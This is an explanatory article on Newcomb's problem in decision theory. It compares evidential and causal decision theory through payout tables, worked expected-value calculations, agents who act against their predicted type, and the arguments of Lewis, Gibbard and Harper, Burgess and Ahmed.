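# Newcomb's problem when an agent acts against the predicted type

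## Newcomb's problem, its four payouts and the two main theories

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The agent can take only an opaque box (one-boxing) or take both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000 (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor examines the agent and forecasts the choice. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know the forecast.

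Most people who take one box leave with $1,000,000 and most who take both leave with $1,000, so it seems better to take one. But by the time of the choice, the million is either in the box or not, and in both cases the second box adds $1,000, so it seems better to take both. These arguments differ over whether to judge an act partly by what it indicates about the prediction or only by what it causes. The difference is easiest to see in agents who don't do what the predictor had reason to expect. Someone who looks like a one-boxer but takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, the largest payout, while someone who looks like a two-boxer but takes one gets nothing.

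The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin David Kruskal, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in a doctoral dissertation and then in a 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which introduced it to other philosophers. According to Cambridge University Press's *Preface to this edition* (2016), he framed it as a conflict between two rules that both seem sensible. One, from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, is to choose the act with the best average payoff, weighting each payoff by how likely it is given that act. The other, dominance, is to choose one act over another if it does better whatever the circumstances.

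### The rules in detail

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out conditions that most authors leave unstated. Neal imagines a facility with two rooms. In the examination room, the predictor studies the participant by harmless means and may also use the participant's history, such as age or grades in past courses. The predictor then makes the prediction and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and nobody can change its contents afterwards. The participant goes to the deliberation room only after this, and has ample time, pen and paper there.

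Thinking can influence the forecast only if it takes place before the predictor prepares the box, in which case one-boxing could be a way of getting the million in the ordinary causal sense. Neal also requires that participants be free to reconsider and change the view they arrived with, in the everyday sense of "free" that is compatible with determinism. The predictor is part of the physical world and does not see the future.

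Some of the other conditions exclude irrelevant motives. Participants care only about money and value each extra dollar as much as the last, so dollar amounts can measure how good an outcome is. They play only once, so they have no reputation to build for later rounds, and they don't care about the predictor's finances. In the standard problem, they also cannot see into the opaque box before they choose. Letting them look makes it a different problem.

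### Four payouts

Two possible forecasts and two possible acts give four outcomes.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes two boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the forecast was, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. A forecast of one-boxing raises the payout of either act by $1,000,000, which is a thousand times as much, but the agent is now choosing only the act.

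The correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and pay the two middle sums. When the forecast is wrong, a predicted one-boxer who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, the highest payout, and a predicted two-boxer who takes one gets $0, the lowest. The value of going against the forecast therefore depends on which forecast was made. It earns a predicted one-boxer an extra $1,000 and costs a predicted two-boxer the only $1,000 available.

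Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays on the puzzle, retells it without boxes. An evil genius has given the agent a sealed envelope containing a cheque, and the agent can either pay the genius £1,000 or refuse. Years ago, the genius scanned the agent's brain to predict the choice, and wrote the cheque for £1,000,000 if the prediction was payment and £1,000 if it was refusal. Paying corresponds to one-boxing, and the payouts are almost the same as in the original. An agent who pays as predicted ends up with £999,000, one who refuses after a prediction of payment gets £1,000,000, one who refuses as predicted gets £1,000, and one who pays after a prediction of refusal gets nothing. One-boxing looks much more like throwing money away in this version, which may indicate how far intuitions about the original depend on the way it is presented.

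### Type, prediction and act

The predictor is often right without seeing the future, so something about the agent at the time of the examination must bear on what the agent will later do. This is the agent's type, which may be a trait, a brain state, a disposition or a rule of choice, and the predictor uses it to forecast the act. In Gallow's version, the type is whatever the brain scan picks up.

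The causal structure is then a fork. The agent's type influences both the prediction, because the predictor reads it, and the act, because it is part of what moves the agent to take one box or two. The prediction determines what goes into the opaque box, and the contents of that box and the act together determine the payout. The act has no causal effect on the prediction or on what is in the box. The act and the prediction are correlated because they share a cause, just as two newspapers can carry the same story because both got it from one agency.

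The predictor's forecast can be wrong in two ways. The predictor can misjudge the agent's type, as when it takes a one-boxer for a two-boxer and the agent then takes one box. It can also judge the type correctly, but the agent acts against that type. Such an act is called a departure.

Suppose the predictor reads types correctly 98% of the time, agents act in line with their types 95% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. Out of 1,000 agents, 950 act according to type, and the predictor reads 931 of them correctly and misreads 19. The other 50 act against type; the predictor reads 49 of those correctly and misreads one. The forecast is right for the 931, and also for the single agent in whom the two errors cancel. That makes 932 out of 1,000:

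0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.932, or 93.2%.

Of the 68 wrong forecasts, 49 occurred because the agent departed from its type and 19 because the predictor misread the type. An observer who knew only that the predictor is right 93.2% of the time could not work out this split, because a predictor that misreads 6.8% of types would have the same accuracy if agents never departed from their types.

The payout also does not show why the prediction was wrong. A person who leaves with $1,001,000 may be a one-boxing type who took both boxes, or a two-boxing type whom the predictor mistook for a one-boxer. Only the first acted against type. Some definitions of the problem allow only the second case. James Joyce, a defender of CDT, for example, requires the agent to be certain of acting in line with the brain state that the predictor examines.

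### Overall accuracy and accuracy given the act

"The predictor is 93.2% accurate" can mean either that 93.2% of all forecasts turn out right or that the predictor correctly forecasts 93.2% of one-boxers and 93.2% of two-boxers. The difference affects the calculations that follow. Neal adopts the second reading and stipulates a single accuracy, R, for both groups. The philosopher Isaac Levi used the first reading in 1975 and concluded that the problem had no determinate solution.

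If 95% of participants take both boxes, a predictor who forecasts two-boxing every time, without examining anybody, is right 95% of the time. But this predictor is wrong about every one-boxer and never puts a million in any box, so that 95% accuracy can't support an argument for one-boxing.

A milder version of this occurs even when the predictor does examine people. If the figures remain 98% and 95% but only 100 of the 1,000 agents are one-boxing types, then 140 agents take one box, made up of 95 one-boxing types and 45 two-boxing types who act against their type. The predictor foresaw one-boxing in 94 of those 140 cases, or 67%. Among the 860 who take both boxes, the predictor was right 838 times, or 97%. Overall accuracy is still 93.2%, but the accuracy rates for those who take one box and those who take both are each equal to 93.2% only when the types are evenly divided.

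### What evidential decision theory computes

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that an agent should choose the act on whose performance the expected value is highest. Its formula goes back to Jeffrey's work of 1965. Armendt states it in terms of the possible consequences of an act, and Gallow in terms of states of the world:

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × V(Sᵢ & A)

A is the act being evaluated. S₁, S₂, … are the possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. Newcomb's problem has two, "the million is in the box" and "the box is empty". P(Sᵢ | A) is the agent's probability for a state given that the agent performs A. V(Sᵢ & A) is the value of performing A in that state, which here is the amount in the payout table. Σᵢ means adding the products over all the states. V(A) is the resulting expected value of the act.

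The important part is the vertical bar. It lets the probability of a full box change with the act, even though the act does nothing to the box. Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and the agent has no further information. Then the agent's probability for a full box is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

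V(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payout, by almost $800,000. If the predictor is 95% accurate, the gap is wider, with $950,000 for one-boxing and $51,000 for two-boxing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the problem with these 95% figures, in pounds. It describes EDT as favouring the act that would be good news. Learning that you are about to take only one box is good news because it suggests that there is a million inside.

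The predictor need not be anything like this good. Write r for the accuracy given either act. One-boxing has the higher value when

r × 1,000,000 > (1 − r) × 1,001,000 + r × 1,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. Adding 1,000,000r to both sides gives 2,000,000r > 1,001,000, so r > 0.5005. By this calculation, one-boxing has the higher expected payout if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At exactly 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, two-boxing is ahead by the $1,000 in the second box.

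The threshold is so low because the prizes are so unequal. For a large prize L and a small prize K, the condition is r > ½ + K/(2L), so with $500,000 in the transparent box the predictor would need to be right more than 75% of the time. When accuracy differs between the acts, the probability of the million given one-boxing must exceed its probability given two-boxing by more than K/L, which is 0.001 when K is $1,000. The population with few one-boxing types easily meets this condition. An agent who knows only those frequencies about their own type values one-boxing at about $671,000 and two-boxing at about $27,000. The lazy predictor does not meet it, because the million is equally unlikely whatever the agent does, so an agent who follows EDT would take both boxes.

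Newcomb's problem is sometimes dismissed as science fiction. Arif Ahmed, who edited the collection that Gallow reviews, has written that no real person has ever faced it or ever will. Neal replies that a predictor accurate enough to make the two theories disagree could work from statistical patterns that very probably exist, using only present-day technology. The theories disagree once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so Neal seems right about that much. Gallow's evil genius has a success rate of only 60%, and the values are still £599,400 for paying and £400,600 for keeping the money.

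### What causal decision theory computes

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* locates the contrast in how probabilities depend on options: CDT counts only causal dependence, where EDT counts evidential dependence as well. The formula differs from EDT's by very little on the page:

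U(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) × V(Sᵢ & A)

U(A) is the causal expected value of the act, and A, Sᵢ, V(Sᵢ & A) and Σᵢ mean the same as before. This formula replaces the conditional probability with P(Sᵢ), the agent's unconditional probability for the state, which is the same whichever act is under consideration. The states must be things that the act has no causal influence over.

David Lewis, in a 1981 paper that is one of the standard statements of CDT, describes the states as dependency hypotheses. Each one fully states how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the present act. Newcomb's problem has two. In the first, the opaque box is full, so taking one box would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,001,000. In the second, the opaque box is empty, so taking one box would yield $0 and taking both would yield $1,000.

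Let m be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Then

U(one box) = m × $1,000,000 + (1 − m) × $0 = m × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = m × $1,001,000 + (1 − m) × $1,000 = m × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead whatever the value of m. An agent who is nearly sure the box is full (m = 0.99) compares $990,000 for one-boxing with $991,000 for two-boxing. An agent who is nearly sure it is empty (m = 0.01) compares $10,000 with $11,000. The predictor's accuracy, r, is not part of these sums, but it may affect m, because an agent who is leaning towards two-boxing and trusts the predictor should think the box is probably empty. A change in m moves both values by the same amount, so an agent who revises m during deliberation still finds two-boxing $1,000 ahead. CDT therefore favours two-boxing whether the predictor is 60%, 90% or 99.9% accurate.

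The result depends on the causal structure being as described. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation were conscious, participants could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation, and a simulated participant's choice would cause the contents of the box. In that case, Neal thinks CDT leads to one-boxing too, because the simulation changes the causal structure. A high value of r alone would not change the calculations.

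CDT can also be defined with a conditional probability, but one based on a different kind of supposition from EDT's. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes supposing that something is in fact so from supposing that it were so. Under the first kind, which EDT uses, the box is probably full if it turns out that the agent takes one box. Under the second, which CDT uses, the box would contain whatever it already contains if the agent were to take one box. The two definitions of CDT agree in Newcomb's problem, though they may not agree in every case.

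### Where the two theories part

Two-boxing is better in each column of the payout table, so it dominates, but a formula is still needed because dominance reasoning sometimes fails badly. The textbook gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Not studying is more fun whether the student is going to pass or fail, so not studying dominates. The argument is absurd, because studying makes passing more likely. With a 90% chance of passing after study and 20% without, and plausible values for the four outcomes, studying scores 0.1 and not studying −0.6.

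Everyone agrees that the student went wrong by using states, "will pass" and "won't pass", that are not independent of the acts. Defenders of EDT and CDT disagree about which kind of independence dominance requires. A defender of EDT requires probabilistic independence, meaning that the probability of each state must be the same whichever act the agent chooses. The contents of the opaque box are not independent in this sense, so on this view the two-boxer repeats the student's mistake. A defender of CDT requires causal independence, which the contents of the box have, because nothing the agent does now will put money in or take it out. On this view the student's mistake was to ignore an effect of studying, and the two-boxer ignores no such effect. The exam example fits both diagnoses, since studying both raises the probability of passing and helps cause it. In Newcomb's problem, the act is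 evidence about the contents of the box but does not affect them, which is the main reason philosophers have kept returning to it.

Philosophers disagree about whether to take one box or both. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% of the 1,071 people who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one box, and 30.8% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The other 714 of the survey's 1,785 respondents skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with the problem, whereas only 27 did so for the question on free will. Specialists in decision theory favour two-boxing much more strongly than other philosophers do.

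## The causal view: the type is already settled and only the act is chosen

For a causal decision theorist, the agent in the deliberation room is choosing between X and X + $1,000, rather than between a million dollars and a thousand. X is the amount already in the opaque box. It depends on the forecast, which depends on the agent's type at the examination, and the agent can no longer change the forecast or that earlier type.

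Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed this view in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, building on a suggestion Robert Stalnaker made in a letter to Lewis. They start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if they performed each possible act. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would get whatever is in the opaque box whether they took one box or two, and taking both would add $1,000.

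### Type and forecast as circumstances

Lewis, in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), reduces the problem to its basic structure. An agent can take or leave some small good. The agent may also suffer a great evil, but is convinced that nothing they do will affect whether they suffer it. Some earlier state, also beyond the agent's control, makes both taking the good and suffering the evil more likely. In Newcomb's problem, the small good is the $1,000, the great evil is missing out on the million, and the earlier state is a two-boxing type.

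Taking the good is then bad news, because it suggests that the earlier state obtains, but Lewis doesn't think this is a reason to decline the good. If the state obtains, declining won't undo it and only keeps the agent from hearing the bad news. EDT favours declining whenever taking the good raises the probability of the evil by more than the value of the good divided by the size of the evil. In Newcomb's problem, that ratio is 0.001, the threshold given earlier. Lewis counts EDT's advice to decline as a refutation of EDT, though he grants that many philosophers who understand the issues very well disagree with him.

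His dependency hypotheses make the reasoning exact. Newcomb's problem has only two, "full regardless" of the act and "empty regardless", because nobody can change the contents after the examination. Without that rule, two more would be possible, one in which the box is full if the agent takes only that box and empty if the agent takes both, and one in which the reverse holds.

A lot hangs on excluding these. Suppose an agent gives probability p to the idea that the contents follow the act, and shares the rest between "full regardless" and "empty regardless". If the contents follow the act, one-boxing is $999,000 better. Otherwise two-boxing is $1,000 better. The net advantage of one-boxing is

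p × $999,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

which is positive as soon as p exceeds one in a thousand. So an agent who follows CDT but has even a slight suspicion of a trapdoor in the box should take one box. Some of the appeal of one-boxing may come from suspicions of this kind, and a causal decision theorist has no quarrel with people who act on them. The disagreement is about agents who are sure that the box has no trapdoor.

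Neither of the remaining patterns includes the agent's type, which matters only as evidence about which pattern holds. Lewis points out that an agent may well wonder whether they can influence a particular causal factor, such as a brain lesion, but cannot rationally doubt that the dependency hypotheses are outside their influence. For instance, an agent might suspect, perhaps correctly, that taking both boxes today would turn them into a two-boxing type, but the predictor read the type they had before.

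The causal argument requires only that the choice have no influence on the prediction. Predicting early is one good way to ensure this, but Lewis notes in an essay on the prisoner's dilemma that the prediction could come at the same time as the choice, or after it, without changing the character of the problem.

### What a departure is worth

The predictor is sometimes wrong, so an agent of either type may face either forecast. That gives four combinations of type and forecast, and the two acts compare the same way in each.

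| Type at the examination | Forecast | Payout for one box | Payout for two boxes | Effect of departing from type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 gain |
| One-boxing | Two boxes (misread) | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 gain |
| Two-boxing | Two boxes | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 loss |
| Two-boxing | One box (misread) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 loss |

The value of a departure depends on the agent's type, not on whether the predictor read it correctly. A correctly predicted one-boxer who takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000, but the departure adds only $1,000 because the million was already there. A correctly predicted two-boxer who takes only the opaque box leaves with nothing, but the departure gives up only $1,000. The opaque box was empty whatever the agent did, so taking it alone was not a failed gamble on the million.

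CDT always compares a payout for a correct forecast with a payout for a wrong one. Hardly anybody receives the payout for a wrong forecast when the predictor is very accurate, and nobody does when it is infallible. Some philosophers conclude that the choice with an infallible predictor is simply between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this step because an agent who takes one box, though certain to get the million, would still have done better by taking both. That seems right if the question is what the agent's act brings about, since a course of action can be profitable even if nobody ever takes it. A critic may still find it odd to base a choice on a payout that nobody will ever receive.

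Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2019) describes a version of the problem in which the agent can see the contents before choosing. In an imaginary game show, contestants see two transparent cups and may take either the left cup alone or both. The right cup always holds $10. The left holds $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to take only that cup, and otherwise nothing. One contestant, Fred, sees $100 in the left cup, takes it, and leaves the $10 behind. The two main characters, Erica the one-boxer and Chloe the two-boxer, both found their left cups empty, so Fred won more than either of them. Yet both agree that he should have taken the $10 as well.

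Chloe thinks the opaque box is the same case with the contents hidden. Erica answers that she and Fred faced different choices because they had different evidence about what each option would bring. She and Chloe, however, had the same evidence about the boxes. Erica's answer is consistent, so the cup example doesn't settle their disagreement, but it does show that the richer of two people didn't necessarily choose better.

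Chloe also makes the comparison fair by comparing both choices over the same series of rounds. In Gallow's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $10,000 and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Over a long series, a two-boxer should expect to find the million in 10% of rounds, so two-boxing averages $110,000 and one-boxing would average $100,000. A one-boxer should expect the million in 90% of rounds, so one-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing would average $910,000. Two-boxing is $10,000 ahead in both series. Erica compares her $900,000 with Chloe's $110,000, and Chloe objects that this compares people who had different amounts of money in front of them. Gallow later has Chloe give up this exact test because of games in which settling on either option makes the other look better, but she keeps the demand for equal opportunities.

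### Before the examination and after it

Before the examination, the agent can still affect X. In the earlier example, the predictor reads types correctly 98% of the time. A one-boxing type has a 98% chance of finding the million, so X is worth $980,000 on average. A two-boxing type has a 2% chance, so X is worth $20,000 on average. Being a one-boxing type at the examination therefore raises the average value of X by $960,000, while taking the second box afterwards adds $1,000.

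A CDT agent who knows that the examination is coming therefore has good reason to become a one-boxing type, whether by training, a binding promise or any other means that works. The agent is still applying the same theory, but with different dependency hypotheses, because before the examination the contents of the box depend causally on what the agent does.

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into two stages as part of the solution. The first stage lasts until the predictor has gained the information it uses, and the second follows. People should commit themselves to one-boxing during the first stage, because this gives them the best chance of a full box, but they should take both boxes in the second. Burgess thinks even the evidence supports two-boxing by then, provided agents use only the evidence they have while deliberating. The high expected payout for one-boxing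 rests on evidence they would have only if they took one box.

The first stage ends when the predictor collects its information, which may be long before it fills the box. Neal's predictor can use a participant's age and grades in past courses, and for the grades, the first stage ended years ago. Some agents, such as Gallow's contestants, never get a usable first stage. They hear about the predictor only once filming begins, after it has studied their brain scans and social media accounts. Burgess's advice to commit to one-boxing comes too late for them, and only the advice to take both boxes still applies.

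Economists use the term "time inconsistency" for situations in which the best plan beforehand is not the best act when the time comes. Kydland and Prescott developed the idea and applied it to central banks. A central bank wants the public to expect low inflation, but once wages and prices reflect that expectation, the bank is tempted to raise employment by creating unexpected inflation. The public foresees this and expects high inflation, and the bank then does best to deliver it, so the economy ends up with high inflation and no extra jobs.

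According to the theory of rational expectations, the public forecasts policy as well as its information allows. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, calls this theory a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem. The public's expectation corresponds to the prediction, and the central bank's choice to inflate corresponds to two-boxing. The bank's best outcome is surprise inflation, which corresponds to getting $1,001,000. The next best is low inflation that the public expected, followed by high inflation that the public expected. The worst is low inflation when the public expected high inflation, which corresponds to leaving with nothing.

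*Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, an essay by a writer with a background in macroeconomics, goes further and argues that the parallel dissolves the puzzle. On this reading, "one box or two?" has no answer until the questioner specifies a point in time. An agent who can commit beforehand should commit to one-boxing, as Odysseus committed himself by being tied to the mast. If the agent hasn't committed by the moment of choice, it should take both boxes. The essay attributes the disagreement to people switching between the two points in time without noticing.

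The parallel describes a CDT agent's position very well, but as a solution it assumes too much. The problem is time-inconsistent only for someone who already accepts that two-boxing is right at the later time, which is the point in dispute. An EDT agent wants to take one box both beforehand and in the deliberation room, and so has no inconsistency to manage. The essay's other illustration, a person who plans to eat half a cookie and then eats all of it, is also a poor match, because that person gives in to temptation, while the agent in Newcomb's problem still wants as much money as possible and has only lost the power to influence the box.

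### Whether the advice is coherent

Recommending one thing before the examination and another after it is consistent, just as it is consistent to advise people to buy insurance before a fire but not after. But it is difficult to follow both recommendations, because someone who decides "I'll become a one-boxer now and take both boxes later" has already decided to take both boxes. If the predictor can read plans, it will see a two-boxing type and leave the opaque box empty.

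Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares this with the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness but no lasting harm. The money depends only on the intention, so by the afternoon the person has either won it or not, and drinking achieves nothing. Burgess takes both puzzles to show that a reason for forming an intention need not be a reason for carrying it out. But a person who sees this at midnight may be unable to form the intention.

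A commitment to one-boxing therefore has three possible outcomes. If it is a pretence, a good predictor will probably notice, and the agent gets $1,000. If it is real and lasts, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. If it is real at the examination but lapses before the choice, the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. CDT ranks the lapse highest, but an agent cannot plan on it, because a commitment the agent plans to drop is a pretence.

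Defenders of CDT can accept this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can hold that it is rational to make oneself the kind of person who takes one box, even though actually taking one box is irrational. They can also concede that an agent who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty failed to prepare properly. They claim only that two-boxing is conditionally rational, meaning that it is the best act given the agent's present circumstances, including any that result from past mistakes. Lewis held a similar view of nuclear deterrence. According to the summary of a 1984 paper in his collected works, forming an effective intention to retaliate isn't wrong in some hypothetical cases, even though carrying it out would be. He thought such cases had no place in serious discussions of public policy.

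The advice would be incoherent if it were always rational to act on the dispositions one would wish to have. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes this as a common assumption there. A causal decision theorist has a specific reason to deny it in this case. The disposition brings in the $960,000 because the predictor detects it and fills the box. The act doesn't affect whether the box is filled, so it doesn't share the disposition's value.

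A different objection concerns sequences of choices. The simplest argument for two-boxing uses the principle that people should not choose an act if they know that an identifiable alternative would leave them better off. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on a book by Arif Ahmed, Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a matching principle for sequences, and that CDT appears to violate the principle for sequences.

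Under the two-stage advice, preparing and then taking one box pays $1,000 less than preparing and then taking both, and the agent knows this. If successful preparation makes it impossible to take both boxes, as a defender could say, the agent has no choice left to make in the deliberation room, and it makes little sense to call the one-boxing irrational. If the agent can still take both, as the encyclopedia's "still freely chosen" implies, the sequence contains a known loss. To be consistent, a causal decision theorist should admit the loss and attribute it to the final act, a $1,000 mistake that came with a disposition worth far more. CDT then gives coherent verdicts on each of the two choices, but against a predictor who reads plans it offers no plan that an agent could adopt at the start and follow rationally to the end.

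### Rewards for predicted irrationality

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they are so smart, they aren't rich. Lewis answers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers never had a million to refuse, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone is very good at predicting behaviour and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded".

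Lewis says that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, meaning that it sets the prize in advance because of a predicted choice. He uses this word instead of "rewards" because a reward is normally given for something a person did, and one-boxing doesn't cause the million to be in the box.

The payouts to agents who act against their type show why the change matters. A one-boxing type who takes both boxes still gets the million, even though the predictor meant to favour one-boxing. A two-boxing type who takes only one box gets nothing. An ordinary reward for one-boxing would go to the second agent, not the first.

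This is the two-boxers' view, and Lewis asked whether one-boxers have to agree. Perhaps both sides must accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, because a good enough predictor could make rationality unprofitable, whatever rationality turns out to be. The taunt would then lose its force, since one-boxers would have to admit that they too could end up poor through being rational. Or perhaps the moral is just another two-boxer belief that one-boxers can consistently reject.

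### The predictor who changes sides

Lewis imagines that the predictor switches its policy. It used to leave a million when it expected the choice that is irrational under CDT, which is always one-boxing. Now it will leave a million only when it expects the choice that is irrational under EDT, whichever that is. If neither choice is irrational under EDT, the predictor will never leave a million. It predicts as well as before, and the agent knows the new policy and is nearly certain that the forecast is correct. If this problem is possible, followers of EDT will miss out on the million because they are rational by their own standard, and they will have expected to.

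Lewis proves that it is impossible. Let p₁ be the agent's probability that the million is in the box given one-boxing, and p₂ the same probability given two-boxing. By the same threshold as before, EDT ranks one-boxing above two-boxing when p₁ > p₂ + 0.001, below it when p₁ < p₂ + 0.001, and level with it when p₁ = p₂ + 0.001. These three cases cover every possibility.

Suppose first that p₁ is smaller than p₂ + 0.001, so one-boxing is irrational under EDT. In that case, the predictor puts the million in the box when it expects one-boxing. Since the agent trusts the prediction, p₁ must be close to 1 and p₂ close to 0. But then p₁ is far greater than p₂ + 0.001, which contradicts the supposition.

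Now suppose that p₁ equals p₂ + 0.001. The choices are tied, neither is irrational, and the predictor never leaves a million. An agent who fully trusts this policy must set both probabilities at exactly 0, because even a mistaken forecast couldn't put money in the box. The probabilities therefore can't differ by 0.001, although Lewis writes only that they are approximately 0, which might seem to allow it.

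Finally, suppose that p₁ is greater than p₂ + 0.001, so two-boxing is irrational according to EDT. The predictor then leaves the million when it expects two-boxing, which makes p₁ close to 0 and p₂ close to 1. This again contradicts the assumption, since p₁ is now less than p₂.

The new problem is impossible even if the predictor is far from perfect, as long as it is accurate enough to make EDT favour one-boxing in the original problem. If the predictor is right with probability r about both one-boxers and two-boxers, the first case requires r to be less than 1 − r + 0.001, or less than 50.05%. The third requires r to be less than 49.95%.

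This is because EDT takes the announcement itself into account. If the predictor convinces the agent that a certain choice goes with $1 million, that choice becomes the better one under EDT, so it can't also be irrational under EDT. The new problem is therefore impossible. The original problem is possible because, under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the agent believes about the forecast.

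The result holds only if the pre-reward is large enough to outweigh everything else and the agent knows about the policy. If a predictor left $500 for expected one-boxers, EDT would still favour taking both boxes and the certain $1,000, but nobody would get rich for being irrational. If a predictor secretly left millions for people who make the choice that EDT calls irrational, followers of EDT could blame their losses on bad luck. Lewis admits that two-boxers in Newcomb's problem have no such excuse, since they knew what to expect.

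### An undefined probability

In discussion, some people suggested to Lewis that the new problem is possible and that EDT recommends two-boxing in it. They imagined an agent who reasons: "I'm going to do what EDT calls rational. That makes it almost certain that there is no million for me. So the rational thing is to take both boxes and get my thousand." This is the first of the three cases, in which one-boxing is irrational. Lewis found a contradiction there because p₁ would have to be close to 1. But p₁ is a conditional probability, the probability of one-boxing and finding the million divided by the probability of one-boxing. This agent is certain of not one-boxing, so the divisor is 0 and p₁ has no value, which removes the contradiction.

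Lewis replies that an agent who is still deliberating isn't yet certain what they will do. If they are certain, the decision problem has collapsed, and EDT's distinction between rational and irrational acts is undefined. If they aren't certain, they must not fully know their own beliefs, their desires or the standard of rationality they will follow. Lewis thinks the standard is the most plausible candidate in this example. He therefore rules out the agent the objection requires, who is deliberating but already sure of doing what EDT recommends.

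The objection works only if the probability of one-boxing is exactly 0. If it is one in a million, p₁ has a value again, the agent's trust in the predictor puts that value close to 1, and the contradiction returns. The claim that certainty ends deliberation is easier to dispute, because people sometimes seem to weigh up a choice while knowing how they will decide. But even a critic who accepts this has to explain how EDT can compare two acts when one of them has no defined expected value.

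### Why Lewis calls it a standoff

Lewis had hoped to show that one-boxers must accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, but he reports with regret that the obvious argument fails. A predictor can make followers of CDT poor even when they know exactly what is going on, but it can't do this to followers of EDT, because they will make whichever choice they know it richly rewards in advance.

The two-boxers' poverty doesn't prove that one-boxers are right. Two-boxers can still think it shows only which choice the predictor favoured, and Lewis remained a two-boxer. But no example will force one-boxers to admit that the same could happen to them, because they can maintain that anyone who knowingly makes the choice that goes with an empty box is choosing badly. To persuade them, a two-boxer would have to argue that only an act's effects count in its favour, which one-boxers deny.

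## The evidential view: the act is evidence of the type

A defender of EDT accepts the payout table but argues that someone who takes both boxes should expect to get $1,001,000 only as often as the predictor errs about two-boxers. If the predictor is right about 90% of them, one in ten leaves with $1,001,000 and the other nine leave with $1,000.

The act is evidence about what is in the box because it indicates the agent's type, which the predictor read. This evidence can be strong. If, as before, the predictor reads 98% of types correctly, 95% of agents act in line with their types, and the two types are equally common, then only 68 of every 1,000 agents who take both boxes find the million. Of those 68, 49 are one-boxing types who acted against their type.

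An agent who has decided to take both boxes should therefore put the chance of being one of those 49 at 4.9%. Trying harder won't raise that chance, because the agent can't choose to be a one-boxing type who takes both boxes. A causal decision theorist agrees with these figures but denies that they count against taking both boxes.

A defender of EDT gives heavy weight to how often each group finds the million. Two-boxers average $1,000 plus $1,000,000 times the share of them who find the million. If the predictor correctly predicts 90% of each group, one-boxers average $900,000. Two-boxers would have to find the million 89.9% of the time to match that, but they find it only 10% of the time.

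### The argument from average returns

The taunt "why ain'cha rich?" is short for an argument that Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, defend. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives their steps:

1. One-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

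Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to play a strategy that everyone knows will do better on average, even if it is irrational according to causal decision theory (CDT).

Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic in the first step, but people disagree about whether an option that is worse in this sense is irrational. In *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, a blog post about Ahmed's 2014 book, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that Ahmed grants that two-boxing is best given the agent's actual situation but thinks this is beside the point. In Ahmed's view, causal decision theorists merely have an intuition that it matters what would happen if they acted otherwise, and people who consistently attend to this do worse than people who ignore it. Schwarz replies that evidentialists also rely on an intuition, one that leads them to give up a guaranteed $1,000.

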